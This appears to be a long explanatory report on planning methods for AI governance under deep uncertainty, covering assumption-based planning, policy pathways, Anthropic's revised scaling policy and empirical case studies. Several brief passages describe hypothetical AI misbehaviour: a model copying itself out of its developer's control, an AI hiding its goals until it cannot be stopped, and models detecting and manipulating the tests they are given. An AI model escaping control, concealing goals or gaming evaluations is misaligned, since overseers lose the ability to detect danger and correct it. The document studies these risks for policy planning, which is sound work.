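Members can check the models' assumed causes and effects in plain language, and ask each witness whether the models' ranges include the future that witness expects. If a sceptic thinks tests will catch almost every dangerous ability, but the analysts assumed that tests miss at least a third, the results don't include the sceptic's future.

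Members can also suggest test runs whose answers everyone knows. If the risk of disaster is set to zero, a rule that slows companies down should never look beneficial. If every country adopts the rule, companies should gain nothing by moving abroad. A surprising result means that the model contains either a mistake or an assumption that somebody needs to explain.

To check whether the results depend on the sample, members can ask the analysts to draw a fresh set of futures and repeat the search. In the tutorial on renewable fuels, the analyst similarly repeated his search on ten resampled versions of the data. The three conditions he kept appeared every time, and the one he dropped appeared nine times. Two other inputs appeared only twice, so a group should be wary of a story that depends on them.

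Members can check the logic by asking in ordinary words about coverage ("How many of the failures does this description miss?") and density ("How often does the policy work even when these conditions hold?"). They should also ask to see a few of the failures outside the box, described as stories, because a summary leaves those out.

Assembly members can't check whether the program matches its description. That takes a second team of analysts with access to the code, ideally a team that the first team's critics have chosen. An assembly would have to budget for this before it starts, since an independent rerun takes weeks and members will want the results while they can still change their questions.

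## How assumption-based planning prepares a policy to change

A group without a computer model, or without a second team to check one, can still test a policy on paper. In assumption-based planning, people take an existing plan, find the assumptions it depends on, and decide what to do if those assumptions fail. When James Dewar and his RAND colleagues devised the method, the US Army was planning up to 30 years ahead by projecting current trends, which became a poor guide when the Soviet bloc collapsed.

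### Finding the load-bearing assumptions

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies an organisation's plans. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly if it proved false. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, and spent heavily preparing to do so. But its plan would have been the same without them, so this assumption was not load-bearing. The Army also assumed that its long-range weapons would work. That assumption was load-bearing, because the plan would have been in serious trouble if they didn't.

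Planners rarely write down everything they assume. To find the unstated assumptions, Dewar and colleagues looked at the choices in a plan and asked what kind of world would make each choice sensible. An army that stresses attack over defence, for instance, must assume something about future wars that favours attack. In a 1990 draft of the Army's doctrine, they found 23 assumptions, of which the drafters had stated 15. Among the examples they print, only the unstated ones were arguably load-bearing.

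The next step is to ask which assumptions could fail during the period the plan covers. Planners look for plausible events, whether or not anyone expects them. For decades the Army assumed it would keep a large force in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy overran Europe, the Europeans asked the Americans to leave, American voters wanted the troops home, or the threat disappeared. Planners thought the last of these was unlikely, but it was the one that happened.

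Experts tend to extrapolate from the news, so the researchers asked 16 RAND staff and Army officers to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and now had to say what the Army should be doing. Before answering, they could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter, such as the United Nations becoming strong enough to enforce its own decisions. Members of a citizens' assembly could do the same by asking ten questions about the world of 2040 before deciding how to regulate AI.

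### Shaping, hedging and watching for signposts

Once planners know which load-bearing assumptions could fail, they choose shaping actions, hedging actions and signposts for each. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) illustrates all three with a plan for dinner at a restaurant. If your car has been unreliable, taking it to a garage is a shaping action, because it makes the assumption that the car will get you there less likely to fail. Asking to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action, because it prepares you for a breakdown. If you have booked a table outdoors, a forecast of rain that morning is a signpost, because it is a sign that your assumption of dry weather may fail.

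The same steps work for a licensing law. Suppose the law assumes that only a few rich companies can train dangerous models. A government could shape the future by making chip sellers report large orders. It could hedge by drafting rules for smaller developers now. A signpost could be a small company's model matching the largest companies' models on a test of dangerous abilities.

To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend describing a world in which the assumption has already failed and working out how the organisation would respond. Planners then look for anything they could do today to keep those responses available.

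A good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found the first requirement more difficult to meet. The Army, for example, assumed that the United States would remain the main keeper of world peace. A United Nations intervention in one conflict would not show that this assumption had failed, and even seven interventions in a row might not settle the question. Planners therefore have to judge in advance which combination of events would show that an assumption has failed.

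They also describe a success at the oil company Shell, as retold by Peter Schwartz. Shell was considering an expensive gas platform that would be profitable only if gas prices stayed high. Prices depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet gas, so Shell's planners worked out what a more open Soviet Union would look like and who might lead it. Their list included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan, and in 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The planners' foresight is impressive, but people are more likely to retell cases in which a signpost worked than cases in which one failed.

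### What a citizens' group could do with it

Assumption-based planning may suit a citizens' group better than modelling because it uses sentences rather than code. Members can't check a program, but they can ask whether a law would still work if small models caught up with large ones. Dewar and colleagues think that insiders are essential for finding a plan's assumptions, but that outsiders may be better at imagining how those assumptions could fail. An assembly could divide the work this way, with officials explaining their choices and members asking what could go wrong. Dewar also suggests showing newcomers the list of assumptions with a note that these are all the planners could think of, since someone will often add one that seems obvious.

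Members can start listing assumptions without agreeing on any probabilities. If the list becomes too long, Dewar and colleagues advise planners to drop the assumptions with the lowest risk, which is roughly importance multiplied by the probability of failure. A group that disagrees about the odds could instead keep every load-bearing assumption that at least one camp thinks may fail.

Planners also cannot use the method to create a policy from nothing or to measure how much damage a failure would do. It encourages people to consider assumptions one at a time. A group might list "small models catch up" and "few countries join" separately and never notice that licensing fails mainly when both happen, which a search of simulation runs could show. The evidence that the method works is mostly users' testimony. Dewar admits that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count, and the 1993 report's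 test is whether planners find it useful.

*A Participative Decision-Making Approach for Deep Uncertain Future* (2022), a thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, combined assumption-based planning with group model building, in which participants draw a causal loop diagram together, much as the civil servants in The Hague did. Members of an organisation went through the steps in two sessions and drew their new strategy as a diagram. They came up with several shaping and hedging actions, and the discussions brought their views of the problem closer together and led them to agree on the actions.

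The thesis also recommends checking closely that participants understand each step, and inviting outsiders to counter the biases that colleagues share. Colleagues who work towards the same goals should agree more easily than an assembly that includes both a sceptic and someone who expects extinction, so their consensus is weak evidence that such an assembly would agree.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

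In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It named capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and promised stricter safeguards for any model that crossed one. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would stop training more powerful models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge.

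Anthropic (2026) says it originally hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, which might then become industry standards or laws. It expected that when a threshold was crossed, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It also knew that a single company probably could not build the safeguards needed for the most capable models, and hoped that by the time they were needed, the dangers would be clear enough for governments to help.

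Part of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have now done so in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks from the leading developers. But Anthropic found that governments moved slowly and policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Its thresholds were also much more ambiguous than it had expected.

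The pledge's load-bearing assumption was that rivals would accept the burdensome parts of the policy, including a pause, so it was not enough for them to have frameworks of their own. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

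Anthropic had partly recognised this. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate. The clause was a hedge, but it mainly protected the company's position in the race and would have left the public with only a promise of lobbying.

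The table below is an invented example of what a planning group might have written beside the pledge in 2023. It is not Anthropic's analysis.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost that it is failing | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals will match the costly safeguards, including a pause | A rival releases a model past the same threshold without equivalent safeguards | Negotiate a pledge that binds each company only if the others sign | Decide in advance how long a lone pause would last and what would follow it |
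| Governments will help by the time the hardest safeguards are due | By a set date, no government requires or helps to provide them | Give regulators test results early | Publish a list of the safeguards that one company cannot build alone, and what it would do without them |
| Tests will show clearly when a model has crossed a threshold | Evaluators cannot say whether a new model has crossed it | Start slow laboratory trials well before anyone needs the results | Treat an unclear result as a crossing |

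If the group had chosen rivals publishing safety frameworks or governments passing AI laws as its signposts, it would have concluded by 2025 that its assumptions were holding. It needed to watch instead whether anyone else would accept the disadvantages of slowing down. This is much easier to see in hindsight, and a group in 2023 could well have chosen the wrong signposts.

Anthropic in effect used the last hedge in the table when it applied stricter safeguards because it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. This protected users, but the company found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to act.

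Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They still see a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. They also worry that other companies will now weaken their own commitments.

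### Mapping routes from one policy to the next

Anthropic's original policy had one planned response to each threshold, and a pause if that response was not ready. Planners who work on floods and water supply often prepare several routes. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues, describes how to draw these routes as a map that looks rather like a metro map. Each line is a policy and ends where that policy stops meeting its goals, and the stations show where a government can change to another policy.

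Planners begin by finding the conditions under which each policy stops working. Suppose a flood barrier is adequate until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. That might happen by 2060 if warming is fast, but not until after 2100 if it is slow. People who disagree about the speed of warming can still agree on the 50-centimetre limit. The planners then list the policies that could take over when each one stops working, rule out sequences of policies that don't fit together, and choose a first step that keeps good options open. Finally, they pick signposts that will show when to switch policies.

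An invented map for AI might contain these entries.

| Policy | Stops being enough when | Possible next policies |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A single incident could do irreversible harm, so lessons from it would come too late | Licensing, or a halt on training |
| Licensing, with tests before release | Testers can no longer tell whether a model is dangerous, or models become dangerous while companies are still using them internally | A halt on training |
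| Halt in one country | Developers abroad pass the same threshold | An international halt, or a return to licensing |

Some decisions permanently rule out later options. If a government lets a company publish an open-weight model, no later law can recall the copies. Preparation also takes time. Suppose a country needs 18 months to set up a licensing authority, but its best signpost gives only six months' warning that incident reporting is about to become inadequate. The country would go without adequate protection for a year unless it did the first 12 months of work now, such as drafting the law and training the testers. It would spend that money unnecessarily in futures where nobody needs a licence, but it would spend far less than if it started licensing now.

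A sceptic and a worried member could draw this map together, though the sceptic would expect never to leave the first line. They would probably still disagree about whether a single incident could already do irreversible harm, but that disagreement would be about present AI systems, on which there is at least some evidence.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a specific safeguard if a specific condition occurs. AI companies have mostly tied these promises to what their own models can do in tests, as Anthropic did with its capability thresholds.

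Such a promise can appeal to people who disagree about the odds. Someone who is confident that no model will reach the threshold gives up little by agreeing to what would follow, while someone who expects a model to reach it soon gains protection. The promise is less attractive if the test may give false alarms, or if the worried person thinks the threshold is too high to provide enough warning.

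If-then commitments resemble part of a pathways map, but they usually leave out alternative routes. Anthropic defined its nearest safeguards in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined, planning to fill them in as it learned more. As the later safeguard levels came closer, it judged that some of the protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A pathways planner would have looked for another route in advance. Anthropic's conditions also covered only the abilities of its own models, while the assumptions that failed were mostly about other companies and governments.

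Version 3.0 adds conditions about competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay its work until it has that argument or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their protections, delaying its work if necessary.

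These conditions do not cover the case that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, and Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. It also says it will often lack the information to know which case applies. Williams and Freund describe the change as a lower starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. It now starts with modest ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026.

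### When prevention fails

Company policies mostly aim to keep a dangerous model from being trained, released or stolen. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they neglect what everyone would do if prevention failed. AI companies, cloud providers, power grid operators and governments would have to act together, but none of them currently knows how the others would react. They have no common vocabulary for failures that spread between fields and no agreed order for alerting one another.

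One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. Another is a cyberattack that disables safety controls in biological laboratories. The companies set triggers for each hazard separately, so neither case has an agreed response.

Mengesha attributes the gap to an uneven burden, since everyone benefits from a well-prepared system but the burden falls on whoever slows down or keeps staff on standby. Companies also dislike fixed triggers because they reduce managers' freedom to respond to competitors. Uncertainty makes this worse. In economic experiments modelled on climate change, players invested much less in preventing a catastrophe when they did not know exactly where the danger point was, even though they understood the stakes.

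As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a public register. A government body would keep a library of failure scenarios, and each company, cloud provider and agency would file its plans for responding to them. Each plan would state what event would trigger action, what the action would be, and how much money and staff had been set aside for it. The body would compare the plans and point out gaps. Mengesha borrows from older systems, such as the international scale for classifying nuclear incidents and the health rules that require countries to report outbreaks within a fixed time. Parties who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still share their plans for responding to it.

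Nobody has tried the register. Mengesha lists several ways it could go wrong, including scenarios that miss the real danger, companies that file plans they don't intend to follow, and officials who treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. Mengesha also describes current company policies as firm promises to halt or withhold models, which fits Anthropic's earlier policy better than its present one. If prevention now depends on weaker promises, planning for its failure matters more, but the company that made those promises would also be filing the plans.

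A citizens' assembly could try the idea on a small scale. It could choose one scenario, ask witnesses from a company, a cloud provider and a ministry to write down separately what they would do in the first week, and compare their answers. The signposts from this exercise could also trigger the emergency powers whose limits an assembly had set in advance.

### Late, secret and disputed signposts

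The planners in the Army exercises knew that some signposts appear too late. Anti-tank weapons, for example, came as a surprise in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Dewar and colleagues advise taking some hedging actions immediately when an assumption could fail without warning. AI testing has a similar delay. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Someone who expects an AI to hide its goals until it can no longer be stopped would see little sense in waiting for signposts, because the first clear one may be the catastrophe itself.

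An AI might also fake the signpost. Dewar and colleagues were thinking of a military opponent that sends false messages. Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees about a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate the tests it is given.

Other information stays secret. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, but it may remove material for legal, commercial, privacy or safety reasons. It must call in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits a significant amount, and Anthropic itself decides whether each condition is met. In the February 2026 version, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. METR's researchers later reported a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is close to that threshold, and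 outsiders cannot see the redacted data that would help them decide whether a model has passed it.

Disputes over whether a signpost has appeared are hard to settle when the party that decides also pays for the response. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since this would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. Under the new policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy still make the final judgement on the risk assessment, although the board and a separate trust must approve some decisions. A citizens' group could ask for an outside panel to judge whether signposts have appeared, and for a rule on how to treat unclear results. A strict rule would cause false alarms, which, as Mengesha points out, damage trust in the system and create pressure to relax it.

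Even a clear signpost is useless if nobody takes the action they promised when it appears. Mengesha suggests that companies could post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. That would make breaking a promise more expensive, but a company in a close race might accept the loss. A law would bind every developer in a country and remove much of the competitive reason that Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge. It would not bind developers abroad, so a planning group would also have to list their behaviour as a load-bearing assumption of the law.

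## What experiments and planning cases show about the methods

Few researchers have tested whether people decide differently after comparing policies across several futures. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched the literature on scenario planning and found only three experiments on people's judgement, all with students. Two of them had opposite results for confidence. Business students became less sure after using scenarios, giving wider ranges for figures such as profit margins (Schoemaker, 1993). Psychology undergraduates became more sure of their 50-year forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996).

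Studies of scenario planning are relevant even though the method does not use a computer to search for failures, because a citizens' assembly would spend most of its time discussing written descriptions of possible futures.

### Scenarios or forecasts in a fisheries decision

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, compared scenarios with forecasts directly. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that would meet several objectives when much about the future was uncertain. All participants used a computer tool that encouraged them to look through a large and varied set of strategies, but some saw scenarios and others saw forecasts. In the Center for Climate Systems Research's project outline of the same title, the forecasts are best-estimate probabilities.

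Both groups explored the strategies in much the same way, but the people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because the scenario group paid more attention to the worst futures.

For example, suppose a generous fishing quota scores 100 if the fish stock stays healthy and 10 if it collapses, while a cautious quota scores 70 and 60. Someone who reads a forecast with a 20% chance of collapse can calculate that the generous quota has the higher expected score, 82 against 68. The cautious quota has the higher expected score only if the chance of collapse is above 37.5%. Someone who sees the two futures side by side will probably notice the 10 and may choose the cautious quota. If 20% is a good estimate, that choice gives up a lot of fish for too little protection. If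 nobody can defend the 20%, the cautious quota looks wiser.

The experiment therefore shows that scenarios change people's choices, but it doesn't show that the new choices are better. The project outline defines the "right" decision as picking the successful adaptive strategy, and the researchers could define success because the fishery was hypothetical. In the dispute over AI, people disagree about whether the cautious option is right.

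With AI, the extra attention to bad futures would probably increase support for strict safeguards, as long as the set of futures included a catastrophe. A sceptic could object that the organisers changed the result by leaving out the odds, without giving anybody a new reason to choose differently. More people chose the same kind of strategy, but the study compared two ways of presenting uncertainty and did not start with opposed camps.

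### Freight experts before and after a day of scenarios

Phadnis and colleagues studied experienced people working on real decisions. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies choosing investments for the next 30 years. The organisers invited people who knew the region well, typically owners of haulage and consulting firms, transport managers at large companies and government planners.

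In the days before the workshop, the experts said in an online questionnaire whether the agency should make each proposed investment, such as a highway or a rail line, and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one scenario at random, keeping a similar mix of employers in every group.

In the morning, each group discussed its own scenario and rated the investments for that future alone. Each expert used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments and to veto one to three as wasteful. The experts then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, they watched videos of all the scenarios and heard how the other groups had voted. Together they picked the investments that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none, then answered the questionnaire a final time.

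The table shows the results of the first two workshops. A judgement counts as changed if the expert gave a different recommendation or level of confidence.

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments judged | 16 | 15 |
| Judgements changed after one scenario | 56% | 71% |
| The same, where the expert had been most confident | 36% | 37% |
| Judgements changed after all the scenarios | 55% | 69% |

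Although most judgements changed, the experts were about as confident as before. At the port, average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after.

Experts who changed their judgements tended to do so in line with the scenario they had worked on. At the port, 63% of changes were favourable when the expert's group had rated the investment useful, and 69% were unfavourable when the group had rated it wasteful. Overall, 47% of changes were favourable and 53% unfavourable.

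There was no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited. Some of the movement may therefore be noise, since people who answer the same questionnaire twice in a week often give slightly different answers. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the state department's had four, so the port's would have picked up more of these small changes, and it did record more changes. The link with the assigned scenario is better evidence, but the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful, so someone who came to like a project during the discussion would have both voted for it and rated it higher afterwards.

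This result suggests a risk in dividing an assembly's futures among small groups to save time. Members who spent a day on only one future, such as Take-Off or Slow Burn, might judge every safeguard by it. They would at least need time to discuss the other futures before they voted.

The most confident experts changed their minds about half as often as the rest. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that some of them had received a scenario matching what they already expected, or had discounted one that contradicted it. A member who arrives certain that AI will kill everyone, or certain that it can't, may be similarly hard to influence. Most members of the public would probably be less certain and so easier to influence, which makes the choice of futures more important.

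The third workshop, at a federal transport agency, tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies. The least flexible committed the agency to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside for that type of infrastructure. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% of the time afterwards. Support for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%.

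The statistical tests treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, though each expert gave 13 of them, so the shift is less certain than the tests imply. If it is real, people who have compared several AI futures may come to prefer if-then commitments to a fixed law or an immediate halt. But half the answers still favoured the least flexible strategy. The researchers point out that American roads and railways were in poor condition, so the experts may have thought some projects were urgent in any future. People who think a halt on AI training is urgent could reason the same way.

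The three workshops tested judgement, confidence and flexibility, but not whether the experts came to agree more with one another. At the state transport department, the share of recommendations in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%. This could mean the experts had agreed to reject a few projects, or that they had become more divided about many.

### Written stories and computer-found scenarios

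*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments and interviews with experts on how people respond to scenario discovery, in which a computer finds the conditions that make a policy fail.

The experiments examined one way to shorten these scenarios, in which analysts rotate the space of inputs. This in effect combines several inputs into one, so fewer limits are needed. In an AI model, for example, the price of chips and the price of electricity could become a single input called "cost of training", with one limit instead of two. The users preferred the simpler, more accurate scenarios that rotation produced, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in meaning. A mixture of chip prices and public trust in government might fit the simulated failures just as well, but it would have no clear meaning.

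Ter Horst and colleagues found that diagonal boundaries did not improve accuracy, so an assembly would probably lose little by telling its analysts to combine inputs only when the result has a plain name.

The interviewed experts found written scenarios easier to understand and most useful for scoping, the early stage when people decide what to examine. They thought the computer-found scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing among them. An assembly could start with written scenarios and add computer-found ones once members have options to compare. The experts reported only what they preferred and thought useful, so this evidence doesn't show whether either kind of scenario leads to better choices.

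### A water agency in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which served about 800,000 people and expected up to 300,000 more by 2025, faced the same trade-off between clear and useful scenarios. Its 20-year plan depended heavily on recycling waste water and refilling local aquifers. RAND researchers held four workshops on how climate change might affect the plan. They surveyed the participants throughout, who included agency managers, technical staff, local elected officials and community representatives. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the workshops so that researchers could refine the approach, and *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) presents the main results.

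In the first three workshops, the researchers compared three ways of presenting the uncertainty. One was a set of four traditional scenarios. The climate became either slightly warmer and wetter or hotter and drier, and the agency either met or missed its goals. There were no shortages in the wetter climate, but in the drier one there were shortages in 19% of years if the agency met its goals and 42% if it missed them.

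Another was a set of probabilistic forecasts. The researchers weighted climate projections from 21 models by how well each model reproduced the past climate and how closely it agreed with the others. They also asked planners and community members how likely the agency was to meet its goals.

The remaining approach was robust decision-making with scenario discovery. The researchers simulated the plan in 200 futures, added up the costs of supplying water and of running short, and counted the plan as a failure if the total exceeded $3.75 billion. It failed in 120 futures, and a combination of three uncertain factors accounted for 70% of those failures.

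The survey answers show how the participants rated traditional scenarios and scenario discovery.

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gives results that planners can use | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Gives information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

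According to Lempert, the traditional scenarios gave the agency much of what it needed, and scenario discovery also started a discussion about plans that could change over time. An assembly might well find scenario discovery even harder than the agency did, because the Californian participants included people who worked on the water system every day.

The researchers also compared nine strategies over the same 200 futures, and the fourth workshop covered adaptive plans. The agency failed in 120 futures if it kept its plan unchanged, and in only 30 if it reviewed the plan every few years and acted when supplies ran low. Investing early in efficiency, recycling or refilling the aquifers reduced failures further, but those strategies were harder to carry out.

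After the fourth workshop, 35% of participants said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, 40% had come to think bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75% had become more confident that its planners could manage the effects. Support for investing soon in efficiency also rose, and the agency decided to do this while monitoring and adapting the rest of its plan. Lempert says the analysis helped it decide. RAND described the work as having "proved very helpful" to the agency, though the method's developers were assessing its success.

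The 40% figure matters for the dispute over AI because the method asks people to set the odds aside, yet many participants still raised their estimates of them. They had some reason to, since they had learned that the plan was more fragile than it looked. Some may also have misread "120 of 200 futures" as a 60% chance of failure. The researchers chose the futures to cover a range of possibilities, so that share isn't a probability.

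The survey measured whether people's views had shifted, but not whether they had moved closer together. The disagreement may have narrowed or widened, depending on whether the people who raised their estimates had been doubtful or worried to begin with. Participants could support the same efficiency measures without resolving their disagreement, because saving water is useful in nearly any climate. Incident reporting may be similarly useful across different AI futures.

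The finding on confidence may also be useful. Lempert concludes that analysts should present the uncertainty together with effective ways of responding to it. If an assembly heard about catastrophic futures one weekend and safeguards the next, its members might spend the time in between frightened or sceptical.

### Seven states and one river

A study of the Colorado River involved many more parties. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's largest dams, carried it out with the seven states that share the water and finished it in 2012. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* covers the study as a case of robust decision-making. It also covers the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, which used the method to identify the triggers for changing its plans.

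The Bureau asked for ideas on closing the gap between water supply and demand, and cities, farmers, environmental groups and others submitted more than 150. Analysts tested four packages of these ideas against many combinations of river flow and water demand up to 2060. The packages reflected different preferences, for example about relying on unproven technology.

The Bureau did not choose a package, and the states still had to negotiate over who would take less water. They signed a drought plan in 2019, after the reservoirs had fallen further. The study probably helped negotiators understand when the system would fail. But parties who can postpone the argument about odds may still disagree about who should bear the burden. AI companies, their customers and the public could have a similar disagreement over licensing.

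### Officials in three Swedish municipalities

Three Swedish coastal municipalities, with between 25,000 and 100,000 inhabitants, tried a simpler version using maps instead of hundreds of simulated futures. Each was considering new housing in an area exposed to rising seas. *Robust municipal decision making* (Wester, 2021) describes three one-day workshops in each municipality, held several weeks apart. Researchers interviewed the 18 officials who took part, including urban planners, traffic planners and landscape architects. They interviewed most of them both before the workshops and three to five months afterwards.

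On the first day, the officials agreed on a goal for the area, broke it down into smaller goals, and asked how often each could fail without ruining the project. One municipality decided that it could accept flood damage to property once in 100 years, but a loss of access for rescue services only once in 1,000 years. On the second day, the officials studied maps of the area at different sea levels and proposed measures. To protect care for the elderly, for example, they could build barriers, move people off the ground floor, or stock up on dried food. The researchers then drew maps of possible policy pathways, and on the third day each municipality chose the pathway it thought best.

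The officials liked working with colleagues from other departments, which they rarely did. They realised that the rescue and social services should have been there. Starting with familiar places made the uncertainty more concrete, and they found the pathway maps clear.

However, Wester reports that identifying local weak points did not necessarily lead to actions that everyone could support. One environmental specialist said that people know they should plan for the worst case, but "you always choose a mid-range scenario". Some officials feared that showing politicians the worst local scenario would look like a scare tactic. In meetings about AI, witnesses who describe human extinction may face the same suspicion, and officials may prefer to leave that future out.

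The dispute over the odds came up again when the officials considered costs. The pathways didn't include any, and the officials thought it unreasonable to present them to politicians without them. They also expected politicians to resist an expensive barrier when nobody could reliably say how often it would be needed. Flood damage might be 50 or 100 years away, but politicians serve four-year terms. An investigator said that decision-makers who can't get a firm answer about the future often choose not to plan for it at all.

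Months later, many of the officials had forgotten parts of the process, including the difference between setting a goal and deciding when it would be acceptable to miss it. They thought three days of workshops was too much to do regularly and that politicians would never attend. They wanted a shorter version but couldn't say which parts to keep. Wester, whose team had developed the method, concluded that it suited the problem but that wider use by municipalities seemed unrealistic.

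A citizens' assembly would avoid some of these difficulties, since its members set aside time for it and don't face re-election. It would still have to hand its recommendations to politicians who do. If it left out costs, its recommendations could meet the same response as the Swedish pathways.

### How often the methods lead to a decision

Most published applications don't get as far as the Californian or Swedish ones. *Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed 37 case studies from 2010 to early 2020 in water, energy, transport and other infrastructure. More than three quarters concerned water, and about half used robust decision-making. About 80% showed how a method could be applied, or were experiments or exploratory research. In the other seven or so, an organisation had asked for the analysis or implemented the results.

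In 65% of the 43 documents reviewed, researchers only mentioned stakeholders or consulted them for information. In the other 35%, stakeholders helped define the problem, choose the measures of success or shape the scenarios, as a citizens' assembly would need to do. None of the documents included an analysis of what the stakeholders wanted and assumed, although differences in these are part of what makes uncertainty deep.

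The methods take a lot of time and expertise, so analysts mostly apply them on behalf of decision-makers. They may also produce recommendations that the organisation would never accept, or results in a form that doesn't fit its procedures for approving projects. Few researchers looked at how the organisation makes decisions. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich relied on published documents in English, so they may have missed much Dutch practice and cases in which a demonstration influenced officials later.

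They also repeat the argument for agreeing on decisions instead of assumptions, but they cite Kalra and colleagues for it, not a study that measured consensus.

They suggest lighter versions as a remedy. In Lakes Entrance, a coastal town in Australia, researchers built adaptation pathways from workshops and focus groups. The signal to change policy was the point at which local people would find conditions unacceptable. The Dutch Delta Programme, which manages flood protection and fresh water, took the parts of several methods that suited its work. The Lakes Entrance approach looks especially suitable for an assembly, because members of the public don't need to run a model to say what they would not tolerate.

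A method can also become routine without affecting decisions. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many companies treated the scenarios as a box-ticking exercise, and only some showed that they had changed their investments, business models or risk management as a result. If a law required AI companies to test their safety plans against a set of futures, many might respond the same way.

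Leaders can also reject the scenarios. In 2005, a new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs human spaceflight, asked for a 20-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for a growing role for private companies and other countries. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the centre in its traditional role.

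The discussions continued, however, and the centre later formed partnerships with industry and took up one of the rejected ideas, that it should bring outside partners together. The study that reports this was co-written by someone who spent more than 30 years at NASA, and an idea's influence is easier to trace when the idea turned out to be right. The case is still useful for AI because the people with the most authority and experience removed a future they found implausible, and private companies now fly people into orbit. Planners can also make the opposite mistake, by keeping an implausible future that never happens.

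### Where these cases differ from the dispute over AI

Most participants in the planning cases were professionals and officials. They knew the roads, ports or pipes in question, so they could tell when a scenario left out something important. The Californian workshops included elected officials and community representatives, but the reported survey results don't separate their answers from those of the staff. Members of the public discussing advanced AI would have much less experience to draw on.

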